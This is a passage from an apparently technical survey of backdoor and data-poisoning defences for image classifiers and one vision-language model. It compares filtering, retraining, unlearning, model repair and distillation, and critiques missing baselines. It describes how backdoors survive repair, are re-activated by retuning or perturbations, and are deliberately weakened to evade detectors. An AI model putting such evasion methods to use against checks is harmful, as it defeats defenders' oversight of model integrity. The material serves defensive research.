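A second attack, which added 3,000 triggered airplanes, cars and horses to the bird class, shows why the protocol measures clean accuracy as well as ASR. At one trigger strength, activation clustering removed a tenth of all clean training images, about 5,000, which is as many as the bird class contains. The trigger stopped working after retraining, but clean accuracy fell by nearly ten percent, roughly what a ten-class classifier loses when it can no longer recognise one class. Judged by ASR alone, the defence would have looked successful. Oddly, the trigger failed even though about 980 poisoned samples remained in the bird class, which Xiang and colleagues do not explain.

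### The first retraining results

Tran and colleagues already retrained networks after filtering in the paper that introduced Spectral Signatures. Their fullest table for a ResNet covers 36 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 250 or 500 poisoned samples. The filter removed all the poisoned samples in 20 of these attacks. In all 36, the retrained network's ASR was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

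The table below shows six of the attacks with 250 poisoned samples, including the four in which the filter missed the most.

| Target class | ASR before filtering | Poison left | ASR after retraining | ASR of a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Bird | 89.5% | 14 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
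| Cat | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The 57 poisoned samples left after filtering in the first row produced an ASR near zero, but that attack was the weakest to begin with, and even all 250 samples together produced an ASR of only 74.2%. The filter also missed the most poison in this attack, probably because a trigger that the network learns less firmly leaves a weaker signal in the features. The table therefore gives little evidence about how many leftover samples a strong attack would need.

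### Why the ASR is not zero without a backdoor

In the last row, a network trained without the trigger still classified 8.0% of the triggered images as cats. These are ordinary mistakes, which are more common when the source class resembles the target class. A trigger that covers or distorts the object can cause more of them.

A fixed pass mark for the ASR is therefore unreliable. A limit of 5% would fail the last row, where no poison was left, and would pass a filter that left the ASR at 4% when the natural rate was 0%. A better test compares the retrained classifier with one trained on clean data, using the same triggered test images for both.

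### How many leftover samples are too many?

Later tests include stronger attacks. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, added 500 to 600 poisoned samples to CIFAR-10, using six barely visible patterns. They used each pattern in attacks from one, three and nine source classes, and trained a wide and a compact ResNet on every poisoned set, for 36 tests in total.

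The filter first estimates the trigger by searching for a small pattern that, when added to images of one class, makes the classifier assign at least 95% of them to another class. It then subtracts this pattern from the images in the suspected target class and flags those whose predicted class changes.

The attack success rate (ASR) was between 86% and 99.9% before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it was never above 4.9%, even though the filter missed up to 85 poisoned samples. In 12 of the 36 tests, more than 30 poisoned samples remained, which Pan and colleagues count as a failed filter, but the ASR in those tests was at most 3.5%. The number of poisoned samples left did not predict the ASR well. The highest ASR, 4.9%, came from a test with 26 samples left, while the test with 85 left had an ASR of 3.5%.

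In the same study, cluster impurity, the best detector in 2019, found none of the 18 attacks on the wide network because its clustering step put each class into a single cluster. Retraining on an unchanged dataset produces the victim model again, so the ASR is as high as with no defence.

Other attacks need far fewer samples than these. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, four of six attacks had an ASR close to 100% at a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. They report that some strong attacks, including Trojan and Dynamic, can succeed with 50 or 100 images. A filter that found 98% of 5,000 poisoned images would leave 100 in the training set.

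### When the defender knows only part of the poison

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a defender deletes only some of the poison. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, where a user asks a company to delete certain records. The company knows exactly which records to delete, so the ideal result is a model retrained without them. When a defender has found only part of the poison, retraining without that part is no longer the ideal result, because the model still learns from the rest. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point.

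Goel and colleagues describe the defender's knowledge with one number:

α = identified poisoned samples ÷ all poisoned samples

In one experiment, 500 CIFAR-10 images were relabelled as class 0, and about three pixels in the bottom-right corner of each were turned white as the trigger. The experiment then deleted a random share α of these images, retrained the network, and measured how often the new network gave test images with the trigger their true label. Here α is the true positive rate (TPR) of a detector that never flags a clean image.

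Retraining brought no improvement until α reached at least 80%. At 80%, 100 poisoned samples remained, still enough to keep the backdoor working. The trends were similar when only 0.2% of the training set, or 100 images, was poisoned.

They ran the same test on plain label errors by swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Accuracy rose steadily as they deleted more of the wrong labels. The contrast makes sense if a network needs only a certain number of poisoned examples to learn a trigger, because deleting any beyond that number would not weaken the attack.

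These results seem to conflict with the 2020 tests by Xiang and colleagues. Both teams planted 500 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10 and trained networks of the ResNet family, but 100 leftover samples preserved the backdoor in one study, while 85 produced an ASR of only 3.5% in the other. The triggers may explain the difference, since white pixels in a fixed corner may be easier to learn than a faint pattern.

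The leftover samples also differed, because Goel and colleagues deleted at random, whereas a real detector tends to miss particular images. After random deletion, the remaining samples could implant the backdoor as effectively as the deleted ones. The 2020 filter misses images that the network still assigns to the target class after the estimated trigger is removed. These images may depend less on the trigger and so be less effective at implanting the backdoor. If so, random deletion overstates the danger of the samples a real detector misses. Retraining once with the detector's leftovers and once with the same number of randomly chosen poisoned samples would test this.

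*Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one test image that the trained model gets wrong because of the attack. It traces the error back to the poisoned training images using influence functions, which estimate how much each training image contributed to a given prediction. The defender then retrains without those images. The method suits someone who discovers the attack once the model is in use, but not someone inspecting a new dataset, who has no known failure to start from.

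In Goel and colleagues' comparison, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned data identified. The method changes the trained model's parameters instead of retraining it, and it reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.9 percentage points. *Potion* (2024), a later study of the same problem, describes this as limited success with severe damage to the model.

### Why no single TPR is safe

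The TPR a defender needs depends on how many poisoned samples the attacker planted and how many the model needs to learn the backdoor. The table compares an attack that works with 50 poisoned samples to one that needs 250.

| Poisoned samples planted | TPR needed to leave fewer than 50 | TPR needed to leave fewer than 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | above 90% | above 50% |
| 2,500 | above 98% | above 90% |
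| 5,000 | above 99% | above 95% |

WaNet on CIFAR-10 is close to the right-hand column, since 250 poisoned samples gave an ASR of only 3.9% in Hou and colleagues' tests. Trojan and Dynamic are closer to the middle column. A TPR of 97% would be ample against 5,000 WaNet samples but could fail against 5,000 Trojan samples, and the defender doesn't know which attack was used or how many samples were planted.

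A given TPR is less reassuring on a larger dataset because, at the same poison rate, more poisoned samples remain after filtering. At a poison rate of 1%, a detector with a TPR of 99% leaves 5 of the 500 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, and 100 of the 10,000 in a dataset of a million images. Those 100 may be a smaller share of their class, which could weaken the attack, but the tests above do not separate the effect of the number of remaining samples from the effect of their share.

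*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports two results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5,000 poisoned samples. HARVEY, the detector introduced in that paper, trains a network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and discards the images that this network fits best. D-ST is an older method that also splits the dataset.

| | D-ST on Blended | HARVEY on WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 98.59% | 98.54% |
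| Poisoned samples left | about 71 | 73 |
| Poison rate of the remaining data | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| ASR of the final model | 55.48% | 1.22% |

The two filters had almost the same TPR and left almost the same number of poisoned samples, but only one model was safe. The attacks were different, and HARVEY ends with ordinary retraining while D-ST has its own training procedure. D-ST also discarded more than half of the clean images, so its 71 poisoned samples made up a larger share of what remained. Any of these differences could have affected whether the model was safe, and the TPR doesn't measure them.

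### SCR against a random filter and an oracle

A low ASR after retraining could have causes other than good detection, such as the smaller dataset or variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues therefore compared SCR with their random filter, which removes as many images from each class as SCR does, with the oracle filter, and with training on the original, unpoisoned dataset.

The figures below are percentages, averaged over the attacks on each dataset. Target-class accuracy is the share of unaltered test images from the target class that the model classifies correctly.

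| Dataset | Training set | Clean accuracy | ASR | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random filter | 94.58 | 93.56 | 92.55 |
| | Oracle filter | 94.87 | 1.11 | 95.26 |
| | SCR | 94.61 | 0.54 | 92.95 |
| | Unpoisoned | 94.97 | not reported | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random filter | 74.34 | 66.52 | 74.78 |
| | Oracle filter | 74.62 | 0.20 | 89.89 |
| | SCR | 74.75 | 0.08 | 86.33 |
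| | Unpoisoned | 74.54 | not reported | 87.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random filter | 62.87 | 59.59 | 67.56 |
| | Oracle filter | 62.98 | 1.12 | 88.22 |
| | SCR | 63.11 | 0.12 | 85.78 |
| | Unpoisoned | 62.96 | not reported | 82.00 |

On CIFAR-10, the random filter barely weakened the attack, so the drop in average ASR to 0.54% must come from SCR's choice of images. SCR can't have failed badly on any of the twelve attacks either, because even if eleven had an ASR of zero, an average of 0.54% would put the twelfth at only about 6.5%.

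The random filter's ASR is lower on the other two datasets, probably because it removes much of the poison by chance. In the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, SCR flagged all 500 poisoned samples and about 307 clean images. If those clean images all belonged to the target class, SCR removed 807 of the roughly 1,000 images in that class. Deleting 807 of those 1,000 images at random would remove about four fifths of the poison and leave about 97 poisoned samples. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 leaves about 404. The average ASR on CIFAR-100 was still 66.5%, which is further evidence that filtering out most of the poison may not be enough.

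SCR's ASR is lower than the oracle's on every dataset, although no filter can remove more poison than the oracle. This is probably because SCR also removes clean images of the target class. A model trained on fewer examples of a class tends to predict that class less often, whether or not the image contains the trigger. Consistent with this, target-class accuracy is 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower with SCR than with the oracle. An ASR below the oracle's therefore probably reflects false alarms rather than better poison removal.

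### What target-class accuracy adds

When a detector's false alarms fall mostly in one class, overall accuracy barely reflects them. If a model's accuracy on one class falls by ten percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by one point on CIFAR-10 and by 0.05 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With the random filter on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with unpoisoned data, but target-class accuracy was 12.2 points lower. That loss matters to a defender who cares about the target class, for example if it is stop signs.

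However, small differences in this measure mean little. The target class has 100 test images in CIFAR-100 and 50 in Tiny ImageNet, so one image changes the result by one or two percentage points. This may partly explain why the oracle filter does better than even the unpoisoned data, by 6.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues do not explain that result.

### Were the rival detectors retrained too?

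Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight rival detectors on TPR and FPR, but their retraining table contains only SCR and its controls. Their results therefore show that SCR's filtering works, but not that it leads to a safer or more accurate model than the rivals' filtering does.

The detection results may not predict the outcome of retraining. On BadNets at a poison rate of 1%, SPECTRE missed 26 poisoned samples and discarded only 25 clean images, although it was given the target class and the amount of poison. Since 26 remaining poisoned samples often have no effect, a model retrained on SPECTRE's filtered data might have had an ASR as low as SCR's and higher target-class accuracy. AGPD missed 146 poisoned samples, more than the 100 that were enough to maintain a similar backdoor in Goel and colleagues' test, so it would have been more likely to fail to remove the backdoor.

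The 2019 benchmark is a better example in this respect, because it used the same retraining procedure for all three detectors. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues reported retraining results for their own filter in the main text and put those for competing filters in a supplement. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* compares the final attack success rate of five defences, but each uses its own training procedure, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the filter from the effect of the training.

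### Choosing a clean core instead of listing suspects

A defender can train a safe model by finding a part of the dataset that is clean and large enough to train on. This doesn't require a list of the poisoned images, so the defender can leave out every doubtful image, even if some of them are clean.

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, Meta-Sift. It assumes that a network trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned samples. This is convincing for dirty-label attacks, because the network would classify a horse as a horse even if its label were "airplane", but less obvious for clean-label attacks, in which the label matches the object. Meta-Sift needs only two passes through the data and can select about 5% of a dataset as clean. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, too few to train a good classifier but enough for the clean reference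 set that many detectors require.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, select a much larger part and train the final model on it. A coreset is a subset that trains a model nearly as well as the full dataset. Their method, ABCS, prefers images about which the network stays uncertain, since it has more to learn from them. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

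H(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · log p(c|x)

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. If it gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally among nine others, the entropy is about 0.08. Networks usually become certain about poisoned samples early in training, so choosing samples with high entropy tends to exclude them.

This is the reverse of Meta-Sift's signal, because the two methods use different networks. Meta-Sift's ideal network has never seen the poison and finds it hard to fit. The network in ABCS trains on everything, including the poison, and finds the poison easy. ABCS works in these steps:

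1. Train on the whole dataset for 10 epochs and use the average entropy of correctly classified images to decide how many images to keep.
2. Train on the whole dataset for another epoch.
3. Train briefly on the uncertain images with softened labels, which spread most of the target probability over all classes. This keeps the network uncertain about them.
4. Compute the entropy of every image, rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, and add them to each image's running total.
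5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40 epochs, keep the images with the highest totals, and train a new model on them.

The running total matters because entropy in a single epoch is unreliable. When Zhao and Wressnegger selected images by their entropy at one point late in training, the selection often contained many poisoned images.

The tests of ABCS on CIFAR-10 used eight attacks, seven of them with 2,500 poisoned samples. The table shows the three attacks that left the most poison in the selection, and Blended for comparison. The Low Frequency attack hides its trigger in the slowly varying parts of an image. The numbers of poisoned samples are approximate, calculated from the two percentages before them.

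| Attack | Share of dataset kept | Poison rate of kept images | Poisoned samples kept | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 53.9% | 0.00% | 0 | 0.77% |
| WaNet | 57.8% | 0.20% | 58 | 0.89% |
| Low Frequency | 54.9% | 0.19% | 52 | 3.04% |
| Adap-Blend | 56.0% | 0.54% | 151 | 5.71% |

ABCS discards roughly 40% of the clean images and, for Adap-Blend, misses 6% of the poisoned ones, which would be poor results for a detector. Yet its clean accuracy averaged 94.4%, the same as with no defence. The network already classifies most of the discarded images with confidence, so removing them has little effect on accuracy. The false positive rate can therefore be misleading, because it treats every clean image as equally valuable.

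The 5.71% ASR for Adap-Blend may come from a weak backdoor or from ordinary error. It is hard to tell which, because the results include no ASR for a network trained on clean data. Either way, ABCS did far better than HARVEY, which had an ASR of 75.4% on Adap-Blend. HARVEY, an earlier method by the same two researchers, tries to separate poisoned and clean images precisely. In their conference slides, Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that an imprecise split is more robust.

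With HARVEY, the Low Frequency attack had a mean ASR of 39.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 51 points. This spread would be expected if the backdoor survived almost fully in two runs and disappeared in the other three. No single model would then have had an ASR near 40%, and a tester who trained only once could have reported either a complete success or a complete failure.

ABCS always discards a large part of the data when it selects a core, and it does not determine whether an attack took place, so it is of little use for tracing poison to a supplier. On unpoisoned data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but lost about one percentage point on Tiny ImageNet. It also depends on the network being more confident on poisoned samples than on clean ones. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose poisoned samples had a higher loss than clean images throughout training,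 could therefore cause ABCS to select poisoned samples over clean ones. The main comparison of eight attacks did not include Narcissus.

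## Repairing a trained model: when a silenced trigger may leave a backdoor

Filtering and retraining require the training data and enough computing power, and a developer who downloads a finished classifier may have neither. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who takes a pretrained model from a public platform and has only a small set of clean images, too few to train a model from scratch. This defender can still try to repair the existing model.

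Pruning switches off neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean images. Other methods reconstruct a likely trigger and teach the model to give images containing it their true labels. Researchers typically supply clean images equal to 1% to 5% of the training set, which is at most 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that repairs need good images from the same distribution as the training data and do much worse with images from other sources.

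A classifier trained from scratch on filtered data is exposed to the trigger only through the few poisoned images the filter missed, if any. A repaired classifier has already learned the backdoor, and repair starts from the parameters that encode it. A low ASR after repair shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the model may have kept most of what it learned about the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that repair can reduce accuracy on individual classes.

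### A score for what remains inside

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared a backdoored classifier with its repaired version and with a clean model, meaning one trained without poison. They wanted to know how closely the repaired model's internal response to triggered images still resembles that of the backdoored model. Their measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, takes three steps:

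1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose output changes most when an image receives the trigger. Record the outputs of the neurons at those positions in all three models, using the same triggered images.
2. In each layer, compute how similar the repaired model's outputs are to the backdoored model's (S_repaired), and how similar the clean model's are (S_clean). The similarity measure equals 1 for identical outputs.
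3. Rescale the result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the N layers:

BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_repaired − S_clean) ÷ (1 − S_clean)

If the clean model has a similarity of 0.3 in a layer and the repaired model has 0.8, the layer's score is 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71.

The coefficient stayed high in repaired models whose ASR was almost zero, especially those repaired with FST, which resets the last layer. Resetting that layer can cut the connection between the trigger's features and the target class while leaving the features in place, which would explain the high coefficient. Models had lower coefficients after repairs that resemble adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately misleading images. For most attacks, repaired models with higher coefficients were also easier to attack again.

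The zero point of this scale is questionable, though. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's parameters, so a neuron at a given position probably has much the same function in both. In a clean model trained separately, the neuron at that position may do something unrelated. A repaired model could therefore score well above zero even if nothing of the backdoor remained. A better zero point would be a model derived from the backdoored one that had passed an independent test of backdoor removal.

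### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested repaired models by their behaviour instead of their internal similarity. If a repair has really removed the backdoor, teaching it to the model again should be about as hard as teaching it to a clean model. In what they call the retuning attack, they trained each repaired model for five more epochs on a small set of images that included a few poisoned samples, then measured the ASR again. The attack requires control over the model's parameters, so it is more useful for measuring repairs than as an example of a realistic threat.

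On CIFAR-10, the retuning set had 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the attack. The table shows the ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 models originally trained at a 5% poison rate. Before retuning, the ASR was at most 5.8% in every row. ANP prunes neurons, BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger, and i-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
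|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never poisoned | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| i-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% |

The first row makes this result convincing because five poisoned BadNets samples had almost no effect on the clean model but fully restored the backdoor in all five models with ordinary repairs. However, the test works only within a narrow range of sample counts, because with too many poisoned samples it measures how fast any model learns a new backdoor. Min and colleagues report that ten BadNets samples would already have raised the clean model's ASR considerably.

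Repair with the true trigger, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images that carry the attacker's trigger. Defenders rarely have the trigger, but this row shows that a repair can make a backdoored model as resistant as a clean one. The other methods' failures are therefore not an unavoidable result of starting from backdoored parameters.

The backdoor did not always return. In ResNet-50, a larger network, retuning raised the i-BAU model's BadNets ASR to only 17.9%. At a poison rate of 1%, the ANP model's ASR for Blended stayed below 1%, lower than the clean model's 2.8%. A low ASR after repair can therefore mean anything from a nearly intact backdoor to one that is hard to bring back.

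### How far a repair moves the model

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The attack success rate (ASR) was measured for mixtures of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions. With ordinary repairs, the ASR exceeded 20% by the time the backdoored model made up over half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to stop soon after the trigger fails, so a little training can restore the backdoor.

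The paper's own repair, PAM, is meant to move the model further from W₀. At each step, it computes the update for a model partway back towards W₀, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that update to the current model. In the setting of the table above, retuning raised the ASR of PAM models to between 2.7% and 8.3%.

The size of the step back strongly affects the ASR after retuning. For Blended, the ASR was 33.3% with a step of 0.1 and 2.7% with a step of 0.5. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender wouldn't know which attack had taken place. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the step by keeping clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%.

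Later studies have repeated the retuning result. Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested three repairs, including two from the table above, and found that the ASR usually rose above 80% after retuning, while clean models resisted retuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied a similar test to a model that answers questions about images. After pruning-based repairs, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR, but the ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair. The comparison included an undefended model but no clean one, so it ranks the repairs without showing how close the best one comes to removing the backdoor completely.

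### When a modified trigger works again

An attacker who can't change the repaired model's parameters can still change the images. Zhu, Liang and Wu searched for one small perturbation that, when added to every triggered image, makes the repaired model choose the target class again. They limited the change to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 levels. On CIFAR-10, they tested seven attacks and six repairs. Four of the repairs had reduced the average ASR to between 2% and 7%, but the perturbation raised it to between 85% and 96%.

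Targeted perturbations can also fool classifiers that have never had a backdoor, so these numbers alone do not prove that one is hidden. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples, and researchers knew about them before the first backdoor attacks. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore ran the same search on clean models. The table shows the average success rates.

| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models | Difference |
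|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 points |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 points |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.2 points |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the attack's success doesn't depend on a backdoor. Even the 8.9-point difference overstates the backdoor's effect, because the average for repaired models includes failed repairs. Neural Cleanse, for example, left four of the seven backdoors fully working. Averaging only the four repairs that had lowered the ASR gives 92.2%, about seven points above the clean models. When the attacker could only submit images and read the scores, the attack's success rate was 57.0% on clean models and 59.9% on repaired ones.

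The difference on Tiny ImageNet is much harder to dismiss, but the backdoor may not be its cause. Fine-tuning on a few images might make any model easier to fool. Repairing a clean model the same way and then attacking it would test this.

Min and colleagues had the same problem, because the first version of their search found perturbations that also worked against clean models. They then used the model repaired with the true trigger as a stand-in for a clean one and penalized perturbations that succeeded against it. The new perturbations raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. Some of this difference comes from the penalty itself, so the retuning result is better evidence that a trace of the backdoor remains.

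### The backdoor direction

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a backdoor is a region in the model's feature space and that the trigger is only one way into it. A repair that blocks the known trigger would then leave other ways in, which they call alternative triggers.

They start by estimating how the trigger moves an image's features. Take the test images that the model classifies correctly and compute their mean feature vector, μ_clean. Add the trigger to the same images and compute the mean again, μ_trig. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

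d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) ÷ ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

If the two means were (1, 1) and (6, 13), their difference would be (5, 12), which has length 13, so d would be about (0.38, 0.92). In the experiments, the vectors had 512 numbers and came from the layer just before the final classification.

As a check, they shifted the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d in a model with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% without a shift to 90% at six tenths of the displacement the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full displacement. They then searched separately for each image for a small pixel change that raises the target class's score and moves the features along d.

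The models were ResNet-18 and VGG-19, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Two repairs, BAN and NAD, received the full test, both on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. BAN fine-tunes the model on clean images while disturbing its neurons. NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean teacher network. The first column gives the original trigger's ASR before repair at a poison rate of 10%. "Search" is the success rate of the per-image perturbations.

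| Attack | Trigger before repair | Trigger after BAN | Search after BAN | Trigger after NAD | Search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3% | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 84.0% | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 88.3% | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The success rate of most of the original triggers fell to about 10%, about the same rate Abad and colleagues measured when they applied triggers to clean models. The perturbations found by search still moved 63% to 87% of images into the target class. NAD had an unusual advantage here because its teacher had been trained on the unpoisoned dataset. A defender with such a teacher would already have a clean classifier and wouldn't need to repair the poisoned one.

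### What the missing control would show

Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the plain triggers. They don't report the targeted search on a model that was never poisoned, so the 63% to 87% has no baseline. They give a perturbation limit of 32/255 in the main text and a default of 8/255 in the appendix, without specifying which applies to the repaired models. If the limit was 32/255, it was more than twice the size Zhu, Liang and Wu used to reach an 85% success rate against clean CIFAR-10 models. Their attack was also harder in one respect, because a single perturbation had to work for all images. Although the networks and training differed, the targeted search could plausibly have produced numbers like those in the table on a clean model.

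Following the backdoor direction doesn't solve this problem. Triggered images in a backdoored model mostly end up in the target class, so d points from the other classes towards the target class. Any perturbation that makes the classifier label a horse as an airplane is likely to move the features roughly that way, with or without a backdoor. At one point, the paper defines the backdoor region as all feature vectors that the classifier assigns to the target class. Under that definition, every successful targeted perturbation lands in the backdoor region, including those that fool a clean model.

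Some of the paper's results suggest that the search exploits something other than the backdoor. WaNet produced the weakest backdoor, with an ASR of about 60%, below the 80% that Yang and colleagues required of a working attack. Yet after BAN, the search succeeded on 82% of images, more often than the real trigger had before the repair. An ordinary targeted search that ignored the backdoor direction showed a similar mismatch on unrepaired models. With a limit of 8/255, it succeeded on 99.1% of images for WaNet but only 22.3% for Input-Aware, whose backdoor was much stronger. If these perturbations worked mainly through the backdoor, a stronger backdoor should have made them easier to find.

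Another experiment is equally ambiguous. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on the perturbed images with correct labels, then searched for new perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, new perturbations within 8/255 succeeded at least 95% of the time for BadNets, WaNet and Blended. They conclude that the backdoor region survived, but a clean model might have given the same result, because training a classifier to resist one set of adversarial examples often leaves it open to new ones.

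The experiment needs the same search, with the same limit, on a clean model and on a clean model that has gone through BAN or NAD. A simpler check would be to aim the search on the repaired models at each of the other nine classes. If a backdoor remains, the attacker's target class should be easier to reach than the rest. Until someone reports such a comparison, the study shows only that a repaired classifier is still easy to fool, as were the clean classifiers in the earlier study.

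This also resolves an apparent conflict between the results of Abad and colleagues and those of Min and colleagues. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on images with the true trigger and correct labels, much like exact purification, and their perturbations often still succeeded. Min and colleagues found that exact purification left models about as resistant to retuning as clean models. Both results can hold if exact purification removes the backdoor but leaves the ordinary weakness to adversarial examples.

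### Backdoors with a low success rate by design

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, consider an attacker who weakens a backdoor before handing over the model. Unlike an attacker who only supplies data, this one controls the training and keeps a copy of the model to test images on beforehand. A low attack success rate can therefore be enough, because the attacker needs only one image that works, while a defender has to find a pattern across many.

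In their tests, four existing detectors detected the ordinary backdoors but missed the weakened ones. One of them, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well the best candidate works. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.91 for an ordinary backdoored model, 0.16 for a weakened one and 0.11 for a clean one.

Riaz and Yu tested whether the weakened backdoors were still useful by taking triggered images that the models did not assign to the target class and adjusting the pixels step by step until they did. This took about two steps on average, compared with about 30 for clean models. However, the images for the clean models had no trigger, so the two cases differ in both the model and the image.

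| | Clean model | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Image without trigger | about 30 steps | not reported |
| Image with trigger | not reported | about 2 steps |

The two missing results would separate the effects. A clean model has not learned to link the trigger to a class, so triggered images would probably also need about 30 steps on it. If so, the weakened model does retain a strong bias. But a large patch or overlay can hide part of the object and lower any model's confidence. The size of the advantage is therefore unknown, although lower confidence alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

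The weakening procedure closely resembles exact purification, since both train the model on triggered images with correct labels. Min and colleagues continued for 20 epochs, while Riaz and Yu stopped once the ASR fell below a chosen limit. If both sets of results hold, the ASR becomes low before the backdoor is gone, so a repair that stops when the ASR is low stops too early.

A classifier retrained on imperfectly filtered data might also have a hidden backdoor, because the leftover poison may have taught it one too weak to show up in the attack success rate (ASR). To check, a tester could fine-tune it and a model retrained after an oracle filter had removed all the poison on the same poisoned images. The comparison would show whether the first model learns the trigger faster.

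### Moving the knowledge to a new network

Distillation is a middle option between repair and retraining. It trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the existing one, the teacher, on clean images. The student has its own parameters and never sees the trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The table compares the ASR of the students with that of the same teachers after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images amounting to 1% of the data. Refool uses a fake reflection as its trigger.

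| Attack | Teacher | Teacher after fine-tuning | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.7% | 0.11% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 99.9% | 0.10% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 92.3% | 0.80% |

Fine-tuning silenced two of the four triggers, and distillation silenced all of them. The distilled students had clean accuracy between 70.4% and 71.0%, about the same as a student with an unpoisoned teacher (70.5%).

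Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the teacher's backdoor being mostly inactive on clean images, so the teacher's outputs give the student little of it to copy. They identified the teacher's channels that contribute most to the target class when the trigger is present, then ranked all channels by their contribution on clean images. The top four trigger channels ranked around the first percentile for WaNet and around the twentieth for BadNets.

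The experiments measured only the original trigger's ASR in the students and did not retune the students. Still, a near-zero ASR is more reassuring here than after a repair, because the student did not start from backdoored parameters. The students trained for 100 epochs on clean ImageNet images, and a defender with that many labelled images could train a classifier without the suspect teacher. When the student trained on computer-generated images instead, its clean accuracy was only about 15%.

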